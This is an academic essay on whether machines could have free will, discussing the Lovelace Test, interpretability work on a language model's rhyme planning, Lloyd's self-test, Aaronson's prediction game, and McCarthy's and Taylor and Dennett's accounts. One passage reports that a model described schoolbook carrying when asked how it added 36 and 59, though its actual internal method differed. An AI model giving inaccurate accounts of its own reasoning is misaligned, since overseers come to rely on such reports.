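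BRUTUS therefore satisfies the first two conditions and fails the third. Its designers may not have foreseen a particular story, but they can explain it from definitions, facts and rules that people wrote. In Brown Alumni Magazine's *The End of Writer's Block* (2007), Bringsjord said that people who love artificial intelligence tend to "lose sight of how little machines do and how much people do", and that BRUTUS cannot read or learn.

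### What the test would need to say about free will

Bringsjord and his colleagues designed the test to detect minds. They cite Lovelace's belief that we should credit computers with minds only when they originate things, and their main example of origination is creativity. Bringsjord discussed free will later, telling Vice in 2014 that if "truly autonomous" free will is part of intelligence, it is extremely hard to see how machines could ever have it. Larry Hauser's *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also treats Lovelace's remark as an objection about free will, the complaint that "we are autonomous, they are automata".

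A result on the Lovelace Test is relevant to free will only with a further premise, such as that a machine is the source of any output its designer cannot trace to what she put into it. With this premise, a machine that passes would meet the source condition for free will. It might still lack alternative possibilities, since the test does not require that the machine could have done otherwise.

The added premise is doubtful because someone other than the designer or the machine could have originated the output. Suppose a program trained on a million books prints a beautiful sentence, and its designers cannot say where it came from. The sentence may have come almost word for word from a forgotten novel in the training data, in which case neither the designers nor the program originated it.

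In people, too, originality and freedom can occur separately. List's friends can explain why he always orders a non-alcoholic drink, and the order isn't creative, but he still chooses it freely if anyone chooses anything freely. A composer may wake up with an original tune in her head and no idea how it got there. She did not choose to think of it, although she can choose whether to write it down. So a machine could have free will even if everything it did failed the Lovelace Test, and passing the test would not show that it had free will.

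### Riedl's objection and the Lovelace 2.0 Test

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports a simpler criticism, that no machine can pass because anyone with the resources to build A can also explain o, given enough time. Riedl says this holds even for systems that learn, since one can deduce the data they would have needed to produce o.

The part about learning systems overlooks that a designer can know what data would be enough to produce a behaviour without knowing how the machine produces it. The engineer whose robot learned from delivery records has all the records, but she still has to experiment to find out what the robot is responding to.

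Riedl's replacement leaves out the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints she can express in ordinary language. The machine has to produce an artefact of that type that satisfies all of them. Riedl's example is a story about a boy who falls for a girl. Aliens carry him off, and she goes on to save the world, assisted by a cat that can talk. A referee can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person, and the result needn't be better than an average, unskilled person could manage. BRUTUS would have little chance of meeting a request like Riedl's example. Riedl noted that most story generators of the time needed somebody to describe the story's world in advance.

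The test also yields a score. Each evaluator begins with one constraint and adds another every time the machine succeeds, stopping at the first failure. Riedl averages the numbers of the tests at which the evaluators stopped, so if three evaluators stop at their fourth, sixth and eighth tests, the machine scores 6. He describes this as the mean number of challenges passed, but it includes the failed one, so this machine passed an average of 5. The test sets no threshold for intelligence, so the score is only useful for comparing machines.

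Under these rules a builder can act as evaluator, because her knowledge of the mechanism doesn't affect whether the story meets a constraint such as including a talking cat. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) describes it as compelling evidence of intelligence if a machine meets such constraints as well as an average person does. But this is poor evidence of free will, because it shows that the machine can follow detailed orders. Lovelace had already granted that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. An order for a story with a cat in it is much vaguer than a punched card and takes far more ability to carry out, but the evaluator still decides what the machine is to do.

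### What developers can explain about trained networks

In 2001 it was reasonable to expect that designers could explain their programs. Today most of the interesting machines are neural networks, whose makers often cannot explain a given output, as Turing predicted for the teachers of learning machines. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) suggests that generative models such as GPT-3, an early large language model, come closer to passing the Lovelace Test than networks that learn from examples labelled by human experts. The paper adds the requirement that a machine be able to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the product as its own idea. A designer could easily make a machine print a claim of authorship, so this requirement needs a way to check that the machine really makes the distinction.

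In the second part of his interview with Mind Matters, Bringsjord was asked about AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that went against all convention. He conceded that trained networks like AlphaGo are black boxes and therefore meet one of his criteria, but denied that they pass the test. He argued that Go is intrinsically easy, in the sense that we can define perfect play and know that an algorithm for it exists, even if no computer could run it in a reasonable time. Similarly, a self-driving car that keeps to its lane has only learned to approximate a very simple function.

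This reply changes the test. The third condition concerns how A produced o, and knowing that some algorithm could in principle have found the move does not explain how AlphaGo found it. To exclude AlphaGo, Bringsjord needs a further condition, that people have no algorithm for the task. He seems content with that, since he says a novel would be a different matter. He would want to verify that the machine had no stored passages, and the novel would have to be "of the right type", with something like Flannery O'Connor's power to make readers feel what a character feels. But a language model that writes verse can no longer be dismissed because its task is easy.

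Researchers have begun to explain how such a model writes verse. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons in a network like this are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from units called *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or a rhyme. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others on the way to the output. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as they expected.

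One of the researchers' prompts was the first line of a couplet, about somebody who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model added a second line about a hunger like that of "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of that line. The researchers had expected it to write one word after another and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

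The researchers also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured only part of what the model was doing, and it did not show how the model determines which earlier words to draw on at each step. People needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, and language models often work with many thousands of words.

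### A verdict that changes while the machine stays the same

In January 2025, nobody at Anthropic could have explained why the model ended its line with the word "rabbit". By April, the company could explain much of it. Assuming one line of light verse is good enough for the Lovelace Test, the model would have passed in January and failed in April without having changed.

It would be odd for an agent to lose a mind, and odder still to lose free will, because its designer learned to explain its output. The test's third condition depends on the designer's knowledge and resources, so identical agents can also get different results at the same time. Suppose that two companies train exactly the same network, but only one employs people who can interpret it. The network fails the test at that company and passes at the other. If passing showed that a network has free will, whether it had free will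 would depend on whom the company employed.

A defender can reply that a test provides evidence, and that a verdict should change when better evidence arrives. A doctor may withdraw a diagnosis after a better scan even though the patient has not changed, and this does not discredit the use of scans. On this reading, the model never originated its rhyme, and in January people lacked the evidence to see this.

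That answers the charge of absurdity, but it leaves the test weak. A designer's failure to explain an output is evidence of origination only if she would probably have found an ordinary explanation had there been one. She would have found one for BRUTUS, since people wrote every rule in it, but she usually can't explain a trained network's output whether or not an ordinary explanation exists. Turing remarked that most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do things "that we cannot make sense of at all", and he didn't think this made the machine intelligent.

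Before the study of the rabbit rhyme, someone could reasonably have suspected that the model wrote the line without a plan and found the rhyme only at the last moment. The explanation made the model look more like something that aims at an ending and works towards it. Yet the discovery counts against the model under the Lovelace Test, because its makers now know how it produced the line.

### An observer who knows everything

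Bringsjord's own remedy is to take the actual developers out of the test. He told Mind Matters that machine learning had made an update necessary, and that he would now appeal more rigorously to an ideal observer, who fully understands everything that went into the system and watches it produce its work. If even this observer cannot explain the output, he said, "we are dealing with something truly astonishing."

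If the test uses an ideal observer, its result no longer depends on who works at the company. But the result still depends on what counts as an explanation, and Bringsjord says only that there should be some formal or mathematical way to define this.

Suppose a complete record of the steps counts as an explanation. A language model's output follows from its numerical settings, the prompt, and any random numbers used to pick its words. Someone with all of these could reproduce the output one multiplication at a time, as they could for any other digital program. Riedl's criticism would then be correct, and one could fail every computer program without examining any of them. This might not trouble Bringsjord. According to Vice, he thinks it "exactly the point" that machines may never pass. But a test that no program could pass can't help anyone find out which programs have minds.

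People might not pass the Lovelace Test either. Bringsjord says that neuroscientists have no idea how a page of John Updike's novel *The Witches of Eastwick* came out of a brain, and he means this as a standard for machines. The comparison is unfair because he judges Updike by what today's neuroscientists know and the machine by what an ideal observer would know. If Updike's brain was a physical system, an ideal observer could record its steps too, including any that happened by chance, and Updike would fail.

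Bringsjord can resist this conclusion because he and Michael Zenzen argue in *SuperMinds* that human thought goes beyond what any computer can compute. But if they are right, that already distinguishes Updike from the machine, and the Lovelace Test is unnecessary.

Suppose instead that explaining an output takes more than a record of the steps, and requires a reasonably short account that a person could understand, such as "it had settled on the word *rabbit* and wrote a line to reach it". Some programs could pass under this rule, because the workings of some networks may have no account shorter than the full record. But the rule would favor a network whose output resulted from millions of small influences with no overall pattern over a machine that acted for good reasons, because the machine's reasons would provide the short account that makes it fail.

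The woman who turned down a job in another city would fail the test for the same reason. Her friends can explain that she refused because she wanted to stay near her mother. If nobody, including her, could explain the refusal, she would pass, but we would be less inclined to say that she was in control of what she did.

*Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), a paper on generative AI and creative agency, takes nearly the opposite view of explanation. It accepts that a creative agent needs some "controlled unpredictability", since an agent that merely follows rules will probably start to repeat itself. But it says that we have better grounds for crediting an agent with creative ability if we know that somebody designed it to be creative, and that its creativity is still not entirely the designer's. On this view, a builder's knowledge can be evidence that a machine is creative. An engineer who has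 seen the part of a program that compares drafts and discards the weak ones has better evidence than a reader who has seen only the finished poem.

The paper also gives credit to agents that can explain afterwards how and why they made something. When a language model gives such an explanation, somebody has to check it. Lindsey and colleagues found that their model added 36 and 59 using two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked it how it had reached 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

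## Unpredictability as a test, and Lloyd's Turing test for free will

In the Lovelace Test, a designer tries to explain a machine's output after seeing it. Other proposals concern whether anyone could have predicted the output beforehand. They start from the common intuition that a delivery robot seems to have little choice about which way it turns at 8:50 if its engineer can say at 8:00 which way it will go. So perhaps a machine with free will would have to be unpredictable even to its builder.

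### Putting chance into a machine

The simplest way to make a robot unpredictable is to give it a source of chance. Alžběta Krausová and Hananel Hazan recommend this in a paper in *Beyond AI* (Romportl, Ircing and colleagues, 2013). They define free will as an independent force that sets its own purposes and can change its intentions "deliberately and unpredictably", as when a driver turns off the usual road because she feels like it. Ordinary software can't provide this unpredictability, because its "random" numbers come from a rule, like the digits of π in Turing's example. Krausová and Hazan therefore suggest adding a generator based on quantum physics, whose numbers no algorithm can exactly reproduce, so that the machine could decide at any time "in a completely illogical way".

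Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, gives chance a smaller role. He defines an agent as having free will if, after making a predictable choice, it can immediately make another one at random. His example is an agent that has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey, and walks if the weather is nice. One sunny day it predictably chooses to walk. A switch then either leaves this choice alone or sets off a random draw among driving, cycling, walking, and staying where it is. The switch's trigger may be partly or completely unknown to the agent, and Sanchis suggests that it could represent an intuition or a change of mood.

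By Sanchis's definition, a chess program does not have free will, which Sanchis considers an advantage of the definition. The program would have free will according to "two-stage" models, in which an agent generates possibilities and then selects one, because it does both. But a programmer could make it satisfy Sanchis's definition by adding a few lines of code. The program would occasionally discard the best move it found and play any legal move instead, though it would then lose more games.

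The usual objection to such proposals, which the physicist Seth Lloyd makes in *A Turing test for free will* (2013), is that chance gives an agent no control. Lloyd says that people flip a coin when they can't make a decision themselves, and the coin then determines the decision. He cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who noted that a decision someone makes by free will is not random. A quantum device that reversed the delivery robot's choice on one morning in twenty would only make the robot slightly worse at avoiding crowds.

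*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) offers a model in which the freest agent is not the least predictable. An agent's nature pulls it towards evil, but it understands that it should do good. A number between 0 and 1 represents how far it can override its nature. At 1, the agent is a saint, who always freely chooses the good. At 0, the agent always follows its nature. Both agents are perfectly predictable. The least predictable agent has a value of 0.5 and does good half the time, but it has less free will than the saint.

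### Briegel's random memories and Hadley's challenge

Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, agrees that "random action is not the same as free action". He says that an agent following a randomised program is still the slave of a program. But he thinks chance can contribute to freedom if it plays the right role.

In his scheme, called projective simulation, an agent stores short episodes of its experience as "clips" in a network. A perception activates one clip, which activates a neighbouring clip with a certain probability, and so on until a clip triggers an action. Some clips are new combinations of old ones, so the agent can run through episodes that never happened. The agent then evaluates the results of its actions and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. A delivery robot built like this might see a crowd on the short street, recall a slow trip through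 a crowd, then recall an alley it once used on a different errand, and put together a route it has never driven. Chance produces variations on what the robot has learned, and the robot can explore them in memory before it acts.

This is a much better use of chance than an occasional coin flip. But the result depends mostly on the memory and the evaluation, and a rule-based generator of random-looking numbers would apparently work as well as a quantum one. Briegel wants quantum randomness to guarantee "genuine spontaneity". *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025) does without that guarantee. It proposes that people make free decisions by using past experience to control the effect of noise in the brain, and it treats the process as deterministic.

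Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, argues that unpredictability is no test of free will, because an automaton can easily have it. He imagines a clockwork figure at a fairground that pours a cup of tea when somebody inserts a coin, and then either drinks it or leaves it. With two cogs inside, the figure can follow a rule that is hard to guess, such as drinking every other time with an exception at every seventh coin. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each would give it ten billion internal states. An observer also couldn't tell whether the figure contained a quantum device or a wheel cut with numbers recorded from one. A Geiger counter responds to quantum events too, and nobody has suggested that it has free will.

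Hadley's own test is to challenge an agent to do something other than what it usually does. A right-handed person almost always signs her name with her right hand, but if somebody asks whether she could do otherwise, she can pick up the pen with her left. Hadley would test a visitor from another planet in the same way, for instance by challenging it to approach a flame. To build a machine that passes, he starts with an ordinary program that weighs several goals and adds a goal called *independence*, which the program satisfies by responding to challenges.

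The engineer could add this to the delivery robot if it can recognise a challenge. Suppose the software subtracts 4 from the other street's total when somebody asks whether the robot could take that street. On the usual school morning, the short street's total drops from 14.2 to 10.2, which is below the long route's 11.6, so the robot takes the short street. It passes the test, as the engineer knew it would. In an article for The Conversation, Hadley wrote that he would accept putting a hand near a flame as evidence because no robot would be programmed to do that, and then described a program designed to meet such challenges. Hadley is a compatibilist, so for him being predictable to its builder doesn't disqualify the robot. But the test shows only that the robot acts differently when its input changes.

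### What Lloyd proved

Lloyd looks for unpredictability in machines that contain no chance at all. He uses the word *decider* for anything that makes decisions, and he assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle simulate those laws. It follows that a Turing machine could simulate how any decider reaches its decisions. (A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite set of rules and never runs out of memory.)

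Lloyd considers problems with yes-or-no answers, and he numbers both the problems and the deciders. He writes *d*(*k*) for decider *d*'s answer to problem *k*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some deciders think forever about some problems without answering, so he defines a function *f*(*d*, *k*) that equals *d*(*k*) if the decider answers and F, for "fail", if it never does. A method for computing *f* would be a universal method of prediction, since it would give any decider's answer to any problem or show that there will never be one.

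No such method exists. Lloyd's proof extends Turing's proof about the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If somebody had the method, she could use it to build a contrary decider. When this decider receives a number *k*, it uses the method to predict how decider *k* answers problem *k*. It then answers no if the method predicts yes, and yes if the method predicts no or "fail". The contrary decider is itself a decider, so it has a number. When it receives its own number, it uses the method to predict its own answer and then gives a different one. The method is therefore wrong, although we supposed that it was always right.

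The proof shows that any method of predicting decisions must fail for some of them, not that every decision is unpredictable. Lloyd adds that we can't determine beforehand which decisions are predictable. The proof also assumes that deciders can think forever, whereas real ones run out of time. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight.

Lloyd gives a second proof for deciders with a time limit. Each is allowed a number of steps, *T*, that depends on the lengths of its description and of the problem. If it has not answered by then, its answer counts as no. Anyone can therefore predict any decision by running the decider for *T* steps. Using a technique that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, Lloyd shows that no general method of prediction can always finish within *T* steps.

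Imagine a table with a row for each of these deciders and a column for each problem. The top corner might look like this, with invented answers:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 4 | no | no | yes | **yes** |
| *g* | no | no | yes | no |

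The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal. In Lloyd's notation, *g*(*k*) = NOT *f*(*k*, *k*). Decider 4 agrees with *g* on the first three problems but not on the fourth, where *g* reverses decider 4's answer. In the same way, *g* differs from every decider in the table on at least one problem.

Suppose that a general method could always compute *f* within the time limit. Reversing a yes or a no takes almost no time, so a machine could also compute *g* within the limit. That machine would be one of the deciders and would have its own row in the table, say row 57. The table records its answer to problem 57 as *f*(57, 57), but Lloyd defined *g* so that this answer is NOT *f*(57, 57). The answer can't be both, so there is no such method. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a machine can compute *g* if it has more time, on the order of *T*² steps.

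Lloyd then considers deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves, and answer questions about what they will decide. By the same reasoning, such a decider must sometimes fail to answer a question about its own future decisions, and if it has a deadline, it can't always predict itself in time. Lloyd adds that simulating itself is less efficient for a decider than simply making the decision.

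### A test that a machine gives itself

Lloyd thinks these results explain why people feel free. Even if the world is deterministic, we generally can't know what we will decide until we have gone through the process of deciding. He turns this into a test of four questions, which the decider puts to itself:

1. "Am I a decider?"
2. "Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?"
3. "Can I model and simulate – at least partially – my own behavior", as well as "that of other deciders?"
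4. "Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?"

Lloyd uses "recursive reasoning" to mean any process that a computer could in principle simulate. A decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that it has free will. Lloyd says that a decider that answers yes to all four is lying.

A thermostat is a decider because it takes in the temperature, processes it, and turns the furnace on or off. But Lloyd says it hardly regards itself as having free will. It has only two internal states, "too cold" and "OK", and cannot model itself. The delivery robot cannot model itself either, because its formula contains no representation of the robot.

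The operating system of a computer or smartphone does pass Lloyd's test. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them. It can simulate other computers if somebody adds memory when it needs more, and it has to take account of itself when it allocates memory. In a conversation Lloyd imagines, the operating system says that it can't know its decisions before it has run its algorithms, and it crashes when the user asks whether it makes them of its own free will. People also pass, since they can't know all their decisions in advance and a computer that simulates the known laws of physics could in principle simulate a brain.

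The last question should be whether the decider can predict every decision it will make. Lloyd proved that a decider can't predict *all* its decisions, but it may still be able to predict many of them. Someone who always drinks tea at breakfast can truthfully say that she can predict tomorrow's choice. With the question reworded, an honest decider of Lloyd's kind must answer no.

Passing the test also does not show that a machine has free will. Lloyd presents it as a test of whether something regards *itself* as having free will. He notes that one could wire a very simple device to answer yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions, but he isn't worried about cheating, because the test is for the benefit of whoever takes it. The test is therefore useless to a builder who wants to know whether her robot has free will. Lloyd claims more than his test supports when he writes that the operating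 system "seems to possess all the criteria required for free will".

Blum and Blum (2022), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, also explain how a deterministic machine could come to believe that it is free, but in a note they reject Lloyd's view that unpredictability generates the feeling of free will. Their design, the Conscious Turing Machine, has many processors, most of which have no access to one another's work. At each tick of a clock, the processors submit small pieces of information to a competition, and the machine broadcasts the winner to all of them. The Blums call these broadcasts conscious thoughts. When the machine has to move in a game like chess, it might broadcast that several moves are possible, then a question about what would follow from one of them, and later its decision. It then has the information that there are options, that it can evaluate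 them, and that the decision came from inside it. According to the Blums, having this information generates the feeling of free will.

The Blums seem to be right about this. People can't predict when they will next sneeze, but sneezing doesn't feel like a free choice. The woman who turned down a job in another city may have known as soon as she read the offer that she would refuse it, and still felt that the decision was up to her.

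Their claim that the machine "rightly" believes in its free will is harder to accept, because they define free will as the ability to violate physics. The machine can, however, rightly believe that it *exercises* free will, which they define separately as choosing the option it believes is most useful. They would not call its deliberation autonomous if an outside operator controlled the decision, for example through a processor whose messages always won the competition.

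### What a builder can still predict

Lloyd sometimes states his result more strongly than he proves it. He writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. But he proves only that a general method, one that has to work for every decider, must *sometimes* take longer than the decider. Particular programs can still have shortcuts. For example, if a program counts to a million and then always outputs yes, an engineer who has read it can predict the output without counting.

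Even when there is no shortcut, the builder can predict the robot's choice with a faster computer. Suppose a newer delivery robot needs 1,000,000 steps to choose a route and its processor performs 1,000,000 steps a second, so it takes one second to decide. The engineer has a copy of the program and receives the same data from the robot's sensors, and her office computer performs a billion steps a second. If her computer needs ten steps to simulate each of the robot's, the simulation takes 10,000,000 steps, or a hundredth of a second. She knows the robot's choice 0.99 seconds before the robot finishes deciding. This does not contradict the theorem, because "time" in Lloyd's proof means the number of steps, and her simulation takes ten times as many as the robot's decision.

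Lloyd describes a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than the brain works and tells her what she will decide before she has decided. He says this would be demoralising, even if it did not take away her sense of free will.

The extra steps can also be a small fraction of the total. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that a program that uses *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that uses *n*² steps, where *n* is the size of the input. For an input of size 1,000, that is about 1,000,700 steps instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson concludes that arguments like Lloyd's don't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, even if she has only slightly more computing power than he does. Bob's free will seems more threatened if Alice can predict him than if he can predict himself.

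Alice must keep her prediction secret, because Bob could defy it if he heard it. Lloyd's contrary decider also works by defiance, since it contains the method used to predict it. The delivery robot contains no copy of the engineer's method, and her expectations don't affect what it does. Aaronson adds that secrecy makes little difference, because Alice can seal her prediction in an envelope and let Bob open it afterwards. If she is always right, he will probably think of himself very differently.

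The more serious obstacle is missing information. To predict at eight o'clock what the robot will do at ten to nine, the engineer has to know how many pedestrians it will estimate are on each street. That depends on events such as a late bus, which she can't foresee with any amount of computing power. But this is a limit on her knowledge of the town, and it would be strange if such a limit gave the robot free will.

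### Whether a correct prediction takes away a choice

List counts his usual non-alcoholic drink as a free choice even though his friends can predict it. Lloyd similarly describes a restaurant in Santa Fe where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then always order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. It would be odd to say that his choice stopped being free once she learned his tastes.

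An argument familiar from discussions of God's foreknowledge seems to prove the opposite. If the engineer knows that the robot will take the long route, the robot can't fail to take it, because nobody can know something false. So the robot has no alternative.

The mistake is in what "must" applies to. It is necessary that if the engineer knows the robot will take the long route, it takes the long route. In symbols, this is □(K → L), with □ for "necessarily", K for her knowledge and L for the long route. It doesn't follow that if she knows this, the robot *necessarily* takes the long route (K → □L). Similarly, it is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried, but a particular bachelor could have married, in which case he would not have been a bachelor. If the robot had expected only 10 pedestrians on the short street, it would have taken that street, and the engineer would not have known that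 it would take the long route, because that would have been false.

The engineer sealed her prediction in the envelope at eight, and at ten to nine nobody can change it. But even if her method never fails, the prediction doesn't force the robot to take the long route. She wrote "long route" because she had worked out what the robot would choose. If the program and its inputs leave only one possible turn, they do so whether or not she writes it down. That may threaten the robot's free will, but the threat comes from determinism, not from her prediction.

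### Aaronson's prediction game

Aaronson does not identify free will with unpredictability, but he tends to see a strong form of unpredictability as necessary for it. He finds it hard to understand why we would still want to say that a system had free will if an outsider could predict it completely, in practice and not just in principle. He asks why we would not instead admit that we now know how the system works.

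Aaronson separates two positions that are both usually called compatibilism. *Weak compatibilism* is the view that Alice can have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal laws. *Strong compatibilism* is the view that she can have it even if somebody has built a machine that predicts all her future choices, and she can check its predictions afterwards. Aaronson's view is compatible with the weak position but not the strong one. He isn't concerned about a God who knows the future, unless somebody could use that knowledge to make actual predictions.

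The restaurant examples answer this poorly because each involves only one habit. Aaronson insists that the accuracy of a prediction and how early it comes both matter. In one brain-scanning experiment he discusses, researchers predicted which of two buttons people would press at least four seconds in advance, but were right only about 60 percent of the time. He does not find moderate success disturbing, since advertisers and salespeople already depend on it. He would find it more disturbing if predictions were 99 percent accurate and came a full minute early.

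Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* describes a game that Aaronson proposed to make the question of free will precise. A questioner interviews a person and a computer model of her brain, and tries to tell which is which. If the model can reproduce her answers, this counts against her freedom. Nobody knows how the game would turn out for people. Building the model would require scanning a brain, and quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If details that no scan can capture influence people's decisions, the model may never be good enough. If they don't, a model could predict most of what people do.

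Both the delivery robot and the robot that learned from delivery records would fail this test at once, because the engineer can copy their programs exactly and give the copies the same inputs. Adding the quantum generator that Krausová and Hazan recommend would not help, because Aaronson doesn't count a system as free in his sense if somebody can state accurate probabilities for what it will do, as physicists can for a radioactive atom. If he is right that free will requires more than randomness with known probabilities, an ordinary digital machine can't have it, however well it reasons, but people might.

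He supports this with an argument about copies. A perfect predictor of Alice would respond to every situation exactly as she would, so no observation could distinguish it from a second Alice. He thinks this raises hard questions, such as which of the two is really her, and how she should make decisions if she might be the simulation.

But a strong compatibilist can also use this argument. Suppose somebody predicts that the woman will refuse the job by running a perfect copy of her. The copy has to read the offer, think about her mother and decide to stay. The prediction is right because it includes her reasons, so it can hardly show that her reasons made no difference. In the same way, the engineer who runs a copy of the robot's program predicts what the robot will do by letting the copy compare the two streets. The engineer's success is therefore no evidence that the comparison had no effect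 on what the robot did, though this doesn't prove that the robot has free will.

The *Scientific American* article adds an example of someone who is predictable *because* she is exercising her will. A toddler who has discovered the word "no" answers every question with it to show that she can refuse. A very short program could reproduce her side of the conversation.

Some predictions give us reason to doubt that a choice was free. Hadley's article describes a magician who shows a volunteer two envelopes, one of which contains £100. The volunteer may pick either, but always picks the empty one. The magician can predict this at least as reliably as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch. But she relied on knowing what he liked, and if he had developed an allergy to chile, she would have expected him to order something else. The magician presumably relies on a trick that works whatever the volunteer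 wants.

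## Whether a deterministic program could have done otherwise

The engineer's sealed prediction does not force the delivery robot to take the long route, but she could make the stronger claim that no other route was possible. Her program always gives the same output for the same input, so the robot could have taken the short street only if someone had changed the code or its inputs. If free will requires alternative possibilities, the robot seems never to have free will.

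A program that uses pseudo-random numbers is still deterministic, because a rule generates those numbers too. John McCarthy, Taylor and Dennett, and Christian List all accept that such a program is deterministic, but deny that this means only one action was open to it. McCarthy looks for the other action in the machine's own calculation, Taylor and Dennett in slightly different situations, and List in a less detailed description of the same situation.

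### Options inside the calculation

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, says that a machine has a basic kind of free will if it works out what would follow from each of several actions and then does the one whose result it prefers. He states this in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, *Result*(*a*, *s*) is the situation that would follow if action *a* occurred in situation *s*. The function covers every available action but does not say which one will occur, so it describes a future that branches. McCarthy then adds a rule for choosing between two actions, which in slightly simplified notation is:

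*Choose*(actor, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if the actor prefers *Result*(*a*₁, *s*) to *Result*(*a*₂, *s*), and *a*₂ otherwise.

A further formula says that the actor does whatever *Choose* selects. The theory now has only one outcome.

His example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. Action A₁ would leave John with $2 million and A₂ would leave him with $1 million, so he does A₁. But to choose A₁ by this rule, he has to compare its result with what A₂ would have brought. The process is deterministic, but one of its steps uses a branching theory, in which John could take either action. That theory is approximate, and in this example it describes the resulting situations only by John's wealth.

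The delivery robot has free will in this sense, because it works out the time and the crowd for each street before it turns. The robot that looks up its route in a table of 10,201 entries does not, although it makes all the same turns. McCarthy makes the same distinction between two programs for noughts and crosses, one that considers its possible moves and one that looks up each position in a table. A builder can tell which kind a program is by reading its code, but an outsider would need an experiment. McCarthy suggests one for apes, in which an ape moves a lever to knock a prize off a shelf to the left or right. Six baffles, set at random in one of 64 ways, then deflect the prize to either the ape or a rival. An ape that practises on 32 of these settings and then succeeds on the other 32 without more trial and error is probably working out where the prize will go.

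Having choices is different from knowing that one has them. McCarthy's formulas represent an actor making a choice, but not the actor's knowledge that it has choices or any desire for more. He says that chess programs compare moves and so have free will in his sense, but are not conscious of having it. A person who drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to knows that she has choices and is trying to have more. McCarthy counts one situation as at least as free as another if she could bring about in it, by a single action, any outcome she could bring about in the other. The delivery robot chooses between two routes, but it never compares situations in this way and has no preference for keeping both routes available.

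McCarthy's theory explains why even a deterministic machine needs to consider options, but a machine can consider an option it doesn't have. Suppose a water main burst on the short street at 8:45 and the robot's map doesn't show it. The robot compares both streets as usual and takes the long one. It has followed the process McCarthy describes, but it could not have driven down the short street. So something besides the robot's calculation has to make the other route possible.

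### The chess program that failed to castle

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, begin with the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it. They count his claim as true if he holes the putt in at least one possible world in a set, *X*, of worlds very similar to the actual one. If *X* is too wide, it will include worlds where years of lessons have turned a hopeless golfer into a champion, and the analysis will imply that anybody could have holed the putt. But they see no good reason to limit *X* to worlds identical to the actual one just before the putt.

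They apply the same reasoning to a chess program that failed to castle (move its king to safety behind a rook). On their view, the program could have castled if it castles in enough situations that differ slightly from the one it was in.

A builder can measure whether a chess program could have castled when it didn't. She saves the position and makes 200 variants in which castling is still legal. In some, an unimportant pawn stands one square further forward. In others, the program has half a second longer to compute, or its pseudo-random numbers start from a different place. If it castles in 70 of the 200, she can reasonably say that it could have castled in the original game. If it castles in none, she may discover that a mistake in the code left castling off the list of moves the program evaluates. In that case it could not have castled, even though the rules allowed the move. Taylor and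 Dennett's formula requires only one successful case, but a builder would want more in case that one was a fluke.

Replaying the original game exactly can't show which program is able to castle. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes a passage in which Taylor and Dennett point out that a chess computer restarted with the same program will play exactly the same series of games. So both the program with the mistake and the one without it would again fail to castle.

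The result of such a test depends on how much the builder varies the situation. The delivery robot takes the short street whenever there are fewer than 28 pedestrians on it, with 3 still on the long one. If the engineer tries every number within 5 of the actual 41, the robot never takes the short street. If she tries every number within 20, it does so in 7 cases out of 41. Taylor and Dennett admit that their notion of similarity is vague and think that reasoning about what might have happened always is. That is a fair defence, since a chess coach also has to decide how different two positions can be before a player's success in one stops being evidence about the other. But this vagueness means that the test has no single correct result, and how precisely it measures an ability depends on the question.

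An incompatibilist will object that none of the 200 positions is the one the program was in. Austin said he was talking about "conditions as they precisely were". He also thought further experiments might confirm that he could have holed the putt, but he could only have experimented with other putts, under at least slightly different conditions. Those experiments would support a claim about his skill, but they wouldn't test whether he could have holed the ball with every atom in the same place.

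### List's two levels

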